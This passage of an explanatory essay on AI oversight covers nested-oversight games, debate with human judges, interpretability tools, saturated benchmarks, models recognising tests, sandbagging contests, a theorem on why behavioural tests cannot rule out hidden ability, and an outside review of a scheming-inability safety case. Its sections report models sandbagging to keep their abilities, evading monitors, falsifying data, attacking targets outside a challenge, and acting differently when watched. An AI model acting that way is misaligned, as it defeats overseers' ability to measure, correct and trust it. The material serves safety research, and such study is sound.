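Engels and colleagues measured both kinds of skill in four games and used the fitted lines to estimate how well nested oversight would work. The estimates below are for a general gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | The overseer's task | Whose skill rises faster with general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | Overseer's | 51.7% |
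| Mafia | As one of five villagers, find the player secretly working against the group | Overseer's | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a deliberately hidden flaw | Overseen system's | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional company's AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Overseer's | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, at 51.7%, but a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. In the other games, a player acting at random almost never wins, so the 13.5% for Mafia may represent more real oversight. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a shorter post by the same team, puts the chance of success close to zero once the gap passes about 1,000 points, though in the full paper Debate levels off near 50%.

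More encouragingly, more capable judges performed better in the Debate game, while greater capability didn't help debaters. This was true on three of the four sets of questions, and on the fourth neither side improved much. Engels and colleagues suggest looking for games like this, where overseers start with an advantage and gain more than their opponents from being smarter.

In Backdoor Code, the overseen side's rating rose faster because stronger models were more likely to produce a flaw that worked at all, not because concealment was outpacing detection. Overseers caught working flaws from strong models about as often as those from weak ones, so in terms of *D*, the catch rate stayed roughly level while the number of serious attempts went up. Engels and colleagues add that many of these flaws would have been obvious to a person and were simpler than real ones, so the level catch rate may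 not last.

None of these figures is a forecast for current systems. The models date from early 2025 or before, and their Arena ratings ran from 1103 to 1377. No two were more than 274 points apart, so the estimates at 400 depend on extending the fitted lines. The estimates also assume that neither side's skill levels off. The overseen models were instructed to deceive, which could be quite different from deception learned in training, and role-playing an escape differs from actually escaping. The overseers were all AI models, so the experiment doesn't give a rating for a person.

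### Debate with human judges

Researchers have also tested debate with human judges. The theory assumes ideal players and reliable checks, so researchers needed to find out whether ordinary judges do better after hearing two sides. In a common design, the debaters can read a text that the judge can't, and this extra information stands in for superior ability.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024) all compared the two. According to the review in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the consultants were people, many of the judges' mistakes occurred because the consultant obscured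 relevant evidence, which an opposing debater has an incentive to point out.

This is good evidence that debate beats listening to one advocate who may well be wrong, but it is weaker evidence about superhuman systems. A judge who hasn't read a story can still understand a sentence that a debater quotes from it, but a quotation may not help a judge who can't follow an argument in advanced physics.

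OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, in which GPT-4 learned from a much weaker model's faulty labels, approached the same problem through training. They popularised a measure called performance gap recovered, which also suits debate:

performance gap recovered = (result with the method − weak result) / (strong result − weak result)

Suppose a weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, and a strong model would be right 90% of the time if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model is right 81% of the time after learning from the supervisor's answers, the method has recovered 21 of the 30 points between them, or 70%. The same calculation could be applied to debate, using the judge's accuracy without help as the weak result and the accuracy of someone who has read the text as the strong result.

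The measure shows how much of a system's ability its overseers get out of it, but a constant score can hide a growing shortfall. If a later model could reach 99%, recovering 70% of the gap would bring it to 87.3%, which is 11.7 points short of its potential, compared with 9 points for its predecessor. Calculating the score also requires ground truth.

More recent experiments have looked at who benefits from debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies training in which a weak judge sees a problem and a stronger model's answer, then decides whether to reward the answer. As the title indicates, the judge decides better when it also sees a critic's argument.

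The two models can instead cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), they work through their disagreement step by step, and the judge checks the result. This beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judges, but did worse than debate with two stronger groups of judges, by 3.7% and 2.8%. One explanation is that strong judges can learn from a clash between debaters, while weak judges find it confusing. The comparison covers only one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, because the choice of judge made no significant difference with a second pair. If the result holds more widely, the best form of assistance changes as systems become more capable relative to their judges, and a method that wins in today's tests could be the wrong one later. Cooperating models can also agree on a mistake.

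*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is perhaps the most important of these studies. It reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with AI models as judges, all on ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to assess. People corrected their views after hearing a debate, but the weaker models did not. Much of the research on scalable oversight, including the work by Engels and colleagues, uses weak models as stand-ins for people because they are cheap and can work through many trials without tiring. If these models respond to arguments differently from people, those experiments could be too pessimistic about debate with human judges. They could also be too optimistic about other methods, since there is no reason to expect the differences to run in one direction.

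The older theory made little allowance for the mistakes people make when they check things. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* accounts for them by requiring two error rates for each application: how often a check lets a false claim through, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose these are 20% and 10%, and a claim has to pass every round. A false claim then survives one round at most 30% of the time (20% + 10%). If the rounds are independent, it survives five rounds at most about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵).

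If every botched check counts against a true claim, only 59% of true claims survive five rounds (0.9⁵), so the overseer rejects up to 41% of the good work. The 0.24% figure is also far too low if the overseer makes the same mistake in every round.

### Can models judge safety research?

Nested oversight would gradually hand the judging over to AI models. Some of their decisions would be easy to check, but others, such as which safety research to pursue, would be harder because even experts rely mostly on their own judgement.

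*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that were at least two points apart and where a researcher felt strongly confident. That left 92 pairs, and a model had to pick the better proposal in each.

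The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would have done so 77% of the time. Nearly all the models were within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models at general agentic work. With so few pairs, each score could easily be off by ten points, so the ranking of the models means little. But the results show no sign that models have become much better at this task as they have improved at others.

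Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, scoring 69%. If those pairs are among the same 92, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence for a possible explanation. When two proposals answer the same question, models seem to give too much weight to how closely each one answers it, even though a proposal can be on topic and still waste a year of work.

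Before discussion, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Discussion and the confidence filter raised this to 68%, and dropping the close calls raised it to 77%. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal. The discussions therefore improved human judgement without any AI help, though leaving out the hard cases also contributed a lot to the final figure.

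A reader commenting on the *TASTE* announcement objected that both sides had put in too little effort. By the reader's estimate, researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 used very little text to reason and had no web search. More time might change both scores, but not the deeper limitation that the "correct" answers are researchers' opinions. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks for disagreeing with them, like the chess engine graded by a grandmaster.

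### Looking inside the model

Debaters and AI assistants give an overseer more to read, but the overseer still has to judge a system by what it writes. Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. If their methods worked well enough, an overseer might be able to tell that a system was hiding an error even if the overseer couldn't find the error.

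The need for AI assistance in oversight is growing. Many developers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs of trouble. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why his team at Anthropic worries that this will catch fewer problems in future. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Overseers who rely on written reasoning could therefore see less of what models are doing as the models become more capable.

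Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at fully understanding how models work by breaking them down into parts that people can interpret. Lindsey now puts more weight on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing where unwanted behaviour comes from. Google DeepMind had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues (December 2025), describes how their team there turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Both companies are still trying to understand models, but they now try to use what they have learned without waiting for a complete account.

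*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer tools for translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The tool starts from activations, the long lists of numbers that represent a model's internal state. One copy of the model turns a list into a written description, and a second copy reconstructs the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to carry much of the information.

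Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The audit revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported these findings with other methods. They also gave the method to AI agents investigating a model with planted bad behaviour. These agents did better than agents without it, and could succeed without seeing the data that had produced the behaviour.

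The descriptions may be wrong, however. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that training rewards only accurate reconstruction of the numbers, so the words don't have to describe the model's thinking accurately or even make sense to people. In principle, the two copies could settle on a private code. The post also notes that Anthropic itself found most of the individual claims in the descriptions implausible. It would be risky to take a description at face value, but it can still be useful as a lead that investigators check in other ways, which is how the audit used it.

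Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its deployed models already use tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. How much they catch will also depend on the model's capability, because a tool that works on one model may work less well on the next.

Even a perfect monitor would help much more with concealed errors than with honest ones. If a system knows that its answer is wrong, a monitor may be able to find some trace of that knowledge. If the system is simply mistaken, there is no such trace to find. For example, many nineteenth-century physicists sincerely believed in the aether, so reading their minds would not have revealed the mistake.

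## Can testers still establish what a model is able to do?

Judging whether a system is still below the oversight threshold requires knowing how capable it is. Developers estimate this with capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, usually run before release. For safety, developers most need an upper limit on the model's ability, which is what tests are worst at providing. The problem grows as models improve, because they reach the top of the tests' scale, recognise that they are being tested, and may hold back.

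### Why a test score is a minimum

Solving a problem shows that a model has the ability, unless it cheated or had already seen the answer. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have worded the question badly or left out a tool it needed. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) quotes the usual conclusion from a 2024 paper by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what AI can do, but not upper bounds.

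Scores also depend on how testers run the test. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised the model's health scores on 22 September because it had misconfigured the test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that other scores rose too, possibly because OpenAI had rerun tests under different conditions.

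Refusals can hide ability as well. OpenAI trains its models to decline some requests that could serve harmful ends. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the company as counting refusals as successes and calling the result a "conservative upper bound". If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and refuses 15, this method raises its score from 60% to an upper bound of 75%. But the 75% allows only for the refusals, and a better prompt might also have corrected some of the 25 wrong answers.

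Outside testers have less control. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Anthropic's safeguards refused some of their requests to Claude Fable 5 or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. Testers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had to search separate logs to find out which model had answered. They couldn't test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

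### When models reach the top of the scale

A test saturates when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes this happening to MMLU, an exam with questions on subjects from genetics to international law. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can honestly score much above 93%. The leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and the differences between them could be due to chance.

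Five recent OpenAI models scored between 95.1% and 95.6% on the health test HealthBench Consensus, but between 51.8% and 64.7% on the harder HealthBench Professional. Anyone who saw only the first set of scores might think the models were equally good.

Models are also nearing the maximum score on newer tests. Lee notes that Claude Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest programming tasks used to measure time horizons. OpenAI has dropped two tests of how well its models resist malicious instructions because recent models saturated them, and Astra scored 99.99% on tests of whether users can override a developer's instructions. A near-perfect score could come from a model that only just passed the hardest part of a test or from one that could have done far more.

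Testers can write harder questions, but this gets expensive. Lee calculates that paying one programmer $50 an hour to attempt a 160-hour task, for comparison with a model, would cost $8,000, and few experienced programmers would have the time. Most tests also use self-contained tasks that are easy to check, so testers could keep adding harder mathematics problems and still learn little about how well a model can plan a research programme.

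### Models that recognise tests

A model that detects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed 12 models transcripts of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions designed to reveal how each model classified them.

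Li and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's earlier ones. Anthropic's rise from 0.76 to 0.89 partly reflects model size, because its lowest score came from the small Haiku model. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83.

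These scores are also minimums, because questions that draw out one model's ability to recognise tests can work badly on another. Using a fixed set of questions lowered scores by up to 0.08.

Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. Testers measure unprompted awareness by looking for remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning. The Claude figures below come from company and outside tests that Li and colleagues cite, and the GPT figures come from OpenAI. Some of the tests were run by Apollo Research, an outside organisation that looks for deception and scheming (the pursuit of hidden goals).

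| Model | Setting | Share with remarks about being tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Apollo's scheming tests | Up to a third |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's tests over the course of training | From 20% to 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
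| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding tasks | 9.6% |

The settings differ too much to read the table as a single trend, but Astra made such remarks more often than the older OpenAI model in both direct comparisons. A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Models that don't reason in writing mention tests less than 1% of the time, though they don't clearly act as if they were unaware of being tested.

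A model can remark more often that it is being tested without being more aware of it. Anthropic counted about 30% more such remarks from Claude Mythos Preview than from Claude Opus 4.6, according to the web page *Evaluation Awareness*. The company attributed most of the increase to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them.

It is hard to tell how much this awareness changes behaviour. Fortune's *'I think you're testing me'* (2025) reports that Apollo could not rule out that it partly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but said more realistic tests were urgently needed. In a later Apollo test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo does not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognised tests and Apollo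 had only three days for testing.

Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges whose rules did not specify whether it could use the internet. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the challenge. It often considered that the setting might be a simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the result is weak evidence of what it would do to real ones.

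OpenAI tried to make its tests more realistic by starting from 54,218 of its employees' real coding tasks and having each model take the next turn. A judge model, asked to pick the original from each pair, chose the simulated version 42.6% of the time, when 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra still mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model made such a remark, it still found about 57% fewer serious problems with Astra than with Sol. This is some evidence that Astra really behaves better, but OpenAI couldn't leave out tasks where a model recognized the test without saying so.

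### Models that hold back

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. Most of the evidence comes from situations that researchers set up to provoke it. Apollo Research reports in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to keep its abilities from being removed, so that it could pursue a long-term goal. The goals in its instructions strongly influenced how deceptively it behaved.

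Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Noah Siegel told models to sandbag and used another model to look for signs of it in their reasoning and answers. In their 2025 experiment, which Mahran describes, the monitor missed 2–6% of successful attempts when the models didn't know they were being monitored, and 16–36% when they did. Newer models may be better at hiding it. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, could sandbag undetected by the company's specialised monitors. The newsletter Transformer quotes OpenAI as saying that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Because OpenAI instructed the model to underperform, the result doesn't show how often Astra does so unasked.

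*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK's AI Security Institute and two partners. One team prepared five models, and another had to find the sandbaggers. The first team had trained two of the models to do worse on some tests unless the question contained a password. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. The organisers could use the password to see what each sandbagger was really able to do.

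The testers spent 160 person-hours reading answers, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missed one that was sandbagging and wrongly flagged all three that were not. In another 80 person-hours, when they could also train the models, they classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

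Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct example from the test restored each sandbagger's full performance. It sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been. But testers who only want to know what a model can do may not care why its score was low.

The contest included only five models, and both sandbaggers came from the same Llama model. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities may be easier to recover when researchers have hidden them than when a model hides them on its own. Training on examples from other tests also failed to restore performance.

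### What a judge cannot see

In October 2026, Mahran published a mathematical theory of the judge's limits that offers an explanation for why better tests may not solve this problem. A judge and a model each divide the possible inputs into groups whose members they can't tell apart. Mathematicians call such a division a partition.

Suppose there are four inputs, each a solution to a maths problem. The reasoning is either valid or flawed, and the answer is either 3 or 8. The judge reads only the answer, so it sorts the solutions into two groups, the 3s and the 8s. The judge sends each solution to a model and accepts any reply that looks the same to it as the solution it sent. Mahran calls this an echo test. One model, Sharp, reads both the reasoning and the answer, while the other, Plain, reads only the answer.

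| Input | What the judge sees | What Sharp sees | What Plain sees | Reply from both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, 3 | 3 | Valid, 3 | 3 | Valid, 3 |
| Flawed, 3 | 3 | Flawed, 3 | 3 | Valid, 3 |
| Valid, 8 | 8 | Valid, 8 | 8 | Valid, 8 |
| Flawed, 8 | 8 | Flawed, 8 | 8 | Valid, 8 |

Sharp hides its ability to spot flawed reasoning by answering exactly as Plain would, and both models pass. The judge learns that each can tell a 3 from an 8, which is a lower bound on their ability, but can't conclude that both can spot the same flaws.

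Now suppose that Plain misreads every 8 as a 3. All four inputs look alike to it, so it gives them all the same reply and fails on at least two. Sharp still passes, so the judge can certify that the models differ. Plain is unlikely to pass by guessing. If it answers "3" with probability *q*, it passes on one 3 and one 8 with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 1/4. If the judge tries each of the two inputs three times, Plain's chance of passing every time is at most 1/64.

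A better judge helps only if Sharp cooperates. Suppose the judge learns to read the reasoning too. An honest Sharp can now repeat all four inputs correctly and prove that it spots flaws. But if Sharp keeps replying "valid", it fails on the two flawed solutions, just as the original Plain does, and the judge can't tell concealment from inability. Mahran proves more generally that a model that makes all the distinctions a weaker model makes could copy the weaker model's behaviour exactly, and that no test of behaviour could then tell them apart, however good the judge.

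The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- A model's reply depends only on how it perceives the current input, so it remembers nothing from earlier tests. Any random choice counts as part of the input.
- Two inputs either look different to a model or they don't, with nothing in between.
- A judge can be certain of catching every missing distinction only if it tries every input, which is impossible for real models.
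- Failing the echo test proves that a model lacks a distinction only if the model cooperates and knows what the judge can see.

The proof also shows only that a suitable set of replies exists. A real model would have to work out how the weaker one behaves and copy it without mistakes, which may be too hard. And telling inputs apart isn't the same as doing useful work, since a program that just repeats its input passes every echo test. The theory still shows that a model's failures alone can't prove inability unless testers assume that the model is trying, but it doesn't show that sandbagging is common or that testers will miss it.

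Testers can get around the theorem in two ways. They can change the model, as Taylor and colleagues did by training it, or use evidence the model can't influence, such as a log it can't edit.

### A safety case under review

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a model with bad aims could cause severe harm inside the company only if it had both basic situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances that it can act on) and the stealth of a top human expert. Gemini 2.5 Pro had done badly on tests of these abilities, so the company concluded it was almost certainly incapable of such harm.

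Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining Google DeepMind's argument that the model was unable to scheme. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found moderate support for the claim that the model couldn't do the test tasks reliably, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the underlying abilities. Nine of the eleven awareness tests essentially checked only whether the model would realise that it had to change a settings file. Google DeepMind also had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming, known as sandbagging.

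The reviewers also objected that the argument relied on human oversight. The company assumed that it would watch the model at least as closely as it watches employees, and that this would stop anyone without exceptional stealth. It didn't specify who would review the model's work, who could stop it or how quickly. Barrett and colleagues point out that AI can act faster than employees, and that volume, fatigue and automation bias weaken human review. In the company's tests, models had swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected.

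The reviewers also give examples of serious harm that involved no stealth. A faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and bad code cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's update cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. These examples weaken the claim that only a very stealthy model could do severe damage. They also show that the argument is partly circular as evidence about the oversight threshold, because it assumes that oversight works against all but the stealthiest models.

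The reviewers also objected that the company relied only on tests of the product. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power also want evidence about how an organisation works. A test result may no longer apply after an update, the testing software may be faulty, and commercial pressure may lead managers to weaken safeguards. The reviewers add that systems able to cause severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no known method can demonstrate by testing behaviour alone.

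Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the paper includes no reply from the company. In the original safety case, the company had acknowledged several of the problems, including sandbagging, weaker oversight of AI than of people, and too few human results for comparison. It still expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors over the following four months. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as exploratory research. If it was research, judging it by the standards of aviation is rather harsh.

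### Claims that tests can still support

Tests can still rank models if they aren't saturated, the models are compared under the same conditions and no model is holding back. In direct contests, as with chess engines, testers can even rank systems that are far better than any human judge. But a ranking doesn't show how far any system is from the point where people stop catching its errors.

Testers can more safely establish a minimum for a model's abilities than a maximum. OpenAI classified Astra as reaching its "Critical" level of hacking ability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Testers can confirm such an ability by checking that the attacks work, even if the model could have done more. Tests could show in the same way that a model has passed the oversight threshold, if anyone knew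 where that threshold was.

A claim that a model cannot do a task needs much stricter conditions than a claim that it can. It should cover a specific task and a specific system, including the system's tools, and testers should repeat the test after every update. They should also train the model on correct examples of the task and find that it still fails, or state that they are assuming the model tried to succeed. Even then, they have shown only that it failed under the methods they used.

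Training on correct examples also requires a source for them. In the sandbagging contest, the examples came from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model than the ones under test. Testers of the world's most capable model have no stronger model to supply examples, and if the task is also beyond human experts, there may be no correct examples to train on.

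## What would count as human-level performance?

People often place the oversight threshold "at human level", where a system becomes as capable as the people checking it. This definition doesn't specify whether those people are median adults, professionals, the world's best experts or a whole organisation. It also leaves open which tasks count, how much time and money each side gets, and how often the system has to succeed.

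Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI system succeeds in 60% of its attempts to repair faulty software, and that each attempt takes five minutes and costs $2. A professional programmer succeeds 90% of the time but takes three hours and costs $200. Most adults couldn't repair any of the faults. With one attempt each, the system is far above the median adult and well below the professional. Three independent attempts by the system cost $6 and have a 94% chance (1 − 0.4³) of including at least one success. That beats the programmer's success rate, but only if somebody can tell which attempt worked.

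Speed and the number of copies matter a great deal to whoever checks the work. A programmer who succeeded 60% of the time and took three hours per attempt would produce a bad repair every seven and a half hours on average. A thousand copies of the system would produce 4,800 bad repairs an hour.

### Levels based on percentiles

Human-level AI is often defined as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) replaced this single goal with a series of levels in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They rate a system's performance by comparing it with people, and its generality by the range of tasks it can do at that standard.

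| Level | Performance required | Example of a system that reaches it on a narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, a chess engine |

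Above level 1, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. If 2% of adults can program, the median programmer is better at it than 99% of all adults. A system that matched the median programmer would be Competent compared with programmers and Exceptional compared with all adults. Morris and colleagues seem to mix these two comparison groups when they rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw.

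To count as Competent AGI, a system must perform at level 2 on "most cognitive tasks". Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high, though probably not 100%, but decline to name a figure. They also leave open which tasks to include, whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory, and whether the people in the comparison may use tools. They suggest that it may be more useful to compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who doesn't.

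*Levels of AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper, rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI, although these systems were already Competent at writing short essays. It proposed no test that would settle such ratings. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, takes a step towards one by classifying the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

### Ten abilities and one score

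*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead counts a system as AGI if it can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, the paper adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on human ability tests. The adapted version has ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score.

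| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Algebra, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving an unfamiliar puzzle | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Updating a list of numbers, following a film | 2% | 4% |
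| Long-term memory storage | Remembering somebody met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Spotting what is wrong with a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, reacting, moving a pointer | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability consists of smaller ones. The 10% for mathematics, for example, is split equally among arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. GPT-4 got full marks for arithmetic, half marks for algebra and probability, and none for geometry or calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the tests so that anyone can run them by hand, and they accept that different graders may reach different totals.

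The score used by Hendrycks and colleagues gives no extra credit for exceeding human performance. Writing speed is worth 1%, so a model that writes a thousand times faster than a person gets the same mark as one that matches human speed. The score measures the abilities of a single educated person, and they explicitly exclude professional know-how and the combined abilities of an economy.

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which means it couldn't keep learning from new experience. Developers work around this by giving a model long documents to read each time or letting it search for information. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is.

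*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the ten scores because great strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. Multiplying the scores together and taking the tenth root, a common way to average quantities that depend on each other, would give GPT-5 a zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired by having no long-term memory, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

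Their definition also leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, notes. This matters for oversight because a system that answers only when asked is much easier to supervise than one that pursues goals for days, yet the two could get the same score.

### AI that could replace the best researchers

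The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, sets a much higher standard. It defines Top-Expert-Dominating AI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such a system could replace the best AI researchers, since AI research is mostly cognitive work, but it would also have to match the best lawyers, novelists and military planners. A system could therefore replace AI researchers long before it met the full definition.

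The group also forecasts an Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes as the full automation of coding. The milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This test accounts for cost, speed and the number of copies, since the company would weigh all three. The software-repair system in the invented example might qualify even though each of its attempts is worse than the programmer's. But a company could prefer to keep the AI without being able to tell whether its code was sound, so this milestone could come before or after the oversight threshold.

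### One system, several verdicts

AI ability is uneven, far above people's on some tasks and below it on others. This jaggedness makes these definitions matter more. The table below profiles an invented system. For simplicity, it treats the ten abilities as equally important tasks and gives full marks on the ten-ability test for anything at or above the 50th percentile.

| Ability | Invented percentile among skilled adults | Invented score out of 10 |
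|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 99 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 95 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 99 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 92 | 10 |
| Working memory | 91 | 10 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 93 | 10 |
| Visual processing | 20 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 30 | 5 |
| Speed | 95 | 10 |

The system scores 79% under the rules of Hendrycks and colleagues, so it isn't AGI. Under those of Morris and colleagues, its level depends on how many tasks count as "most". If seven out of ten are enough, it is Expert AGI, because it is at or above the 90th percentile on seven. If it needs nine, it is Emerging AGI, two levels lower, because its ninth-best ability is at the 20th percentile. It is far from Top-Expert-Dominating AI on any reading.

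Conversely, if a system matched a well-educated adult on all ten abilities but had never learned law, medicine or accounting, it would score 100% and count as AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. Morris and colleagues compare a system with people who have the skill in question, so it might not reach even their Competent level in much professional work.

Real systems also get mixed results, though their weaknesses have become harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) concludes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He had it recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors in the result, which he thought would have taken people months. But the first version was joyless, and when he asked why a poem's rhythm or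 word choice mattered, the model gave confident readings that didn't account for what Auden had said about the poems. It fixed each problem in minutes, but only after he pointed it out.

### Who took the test?

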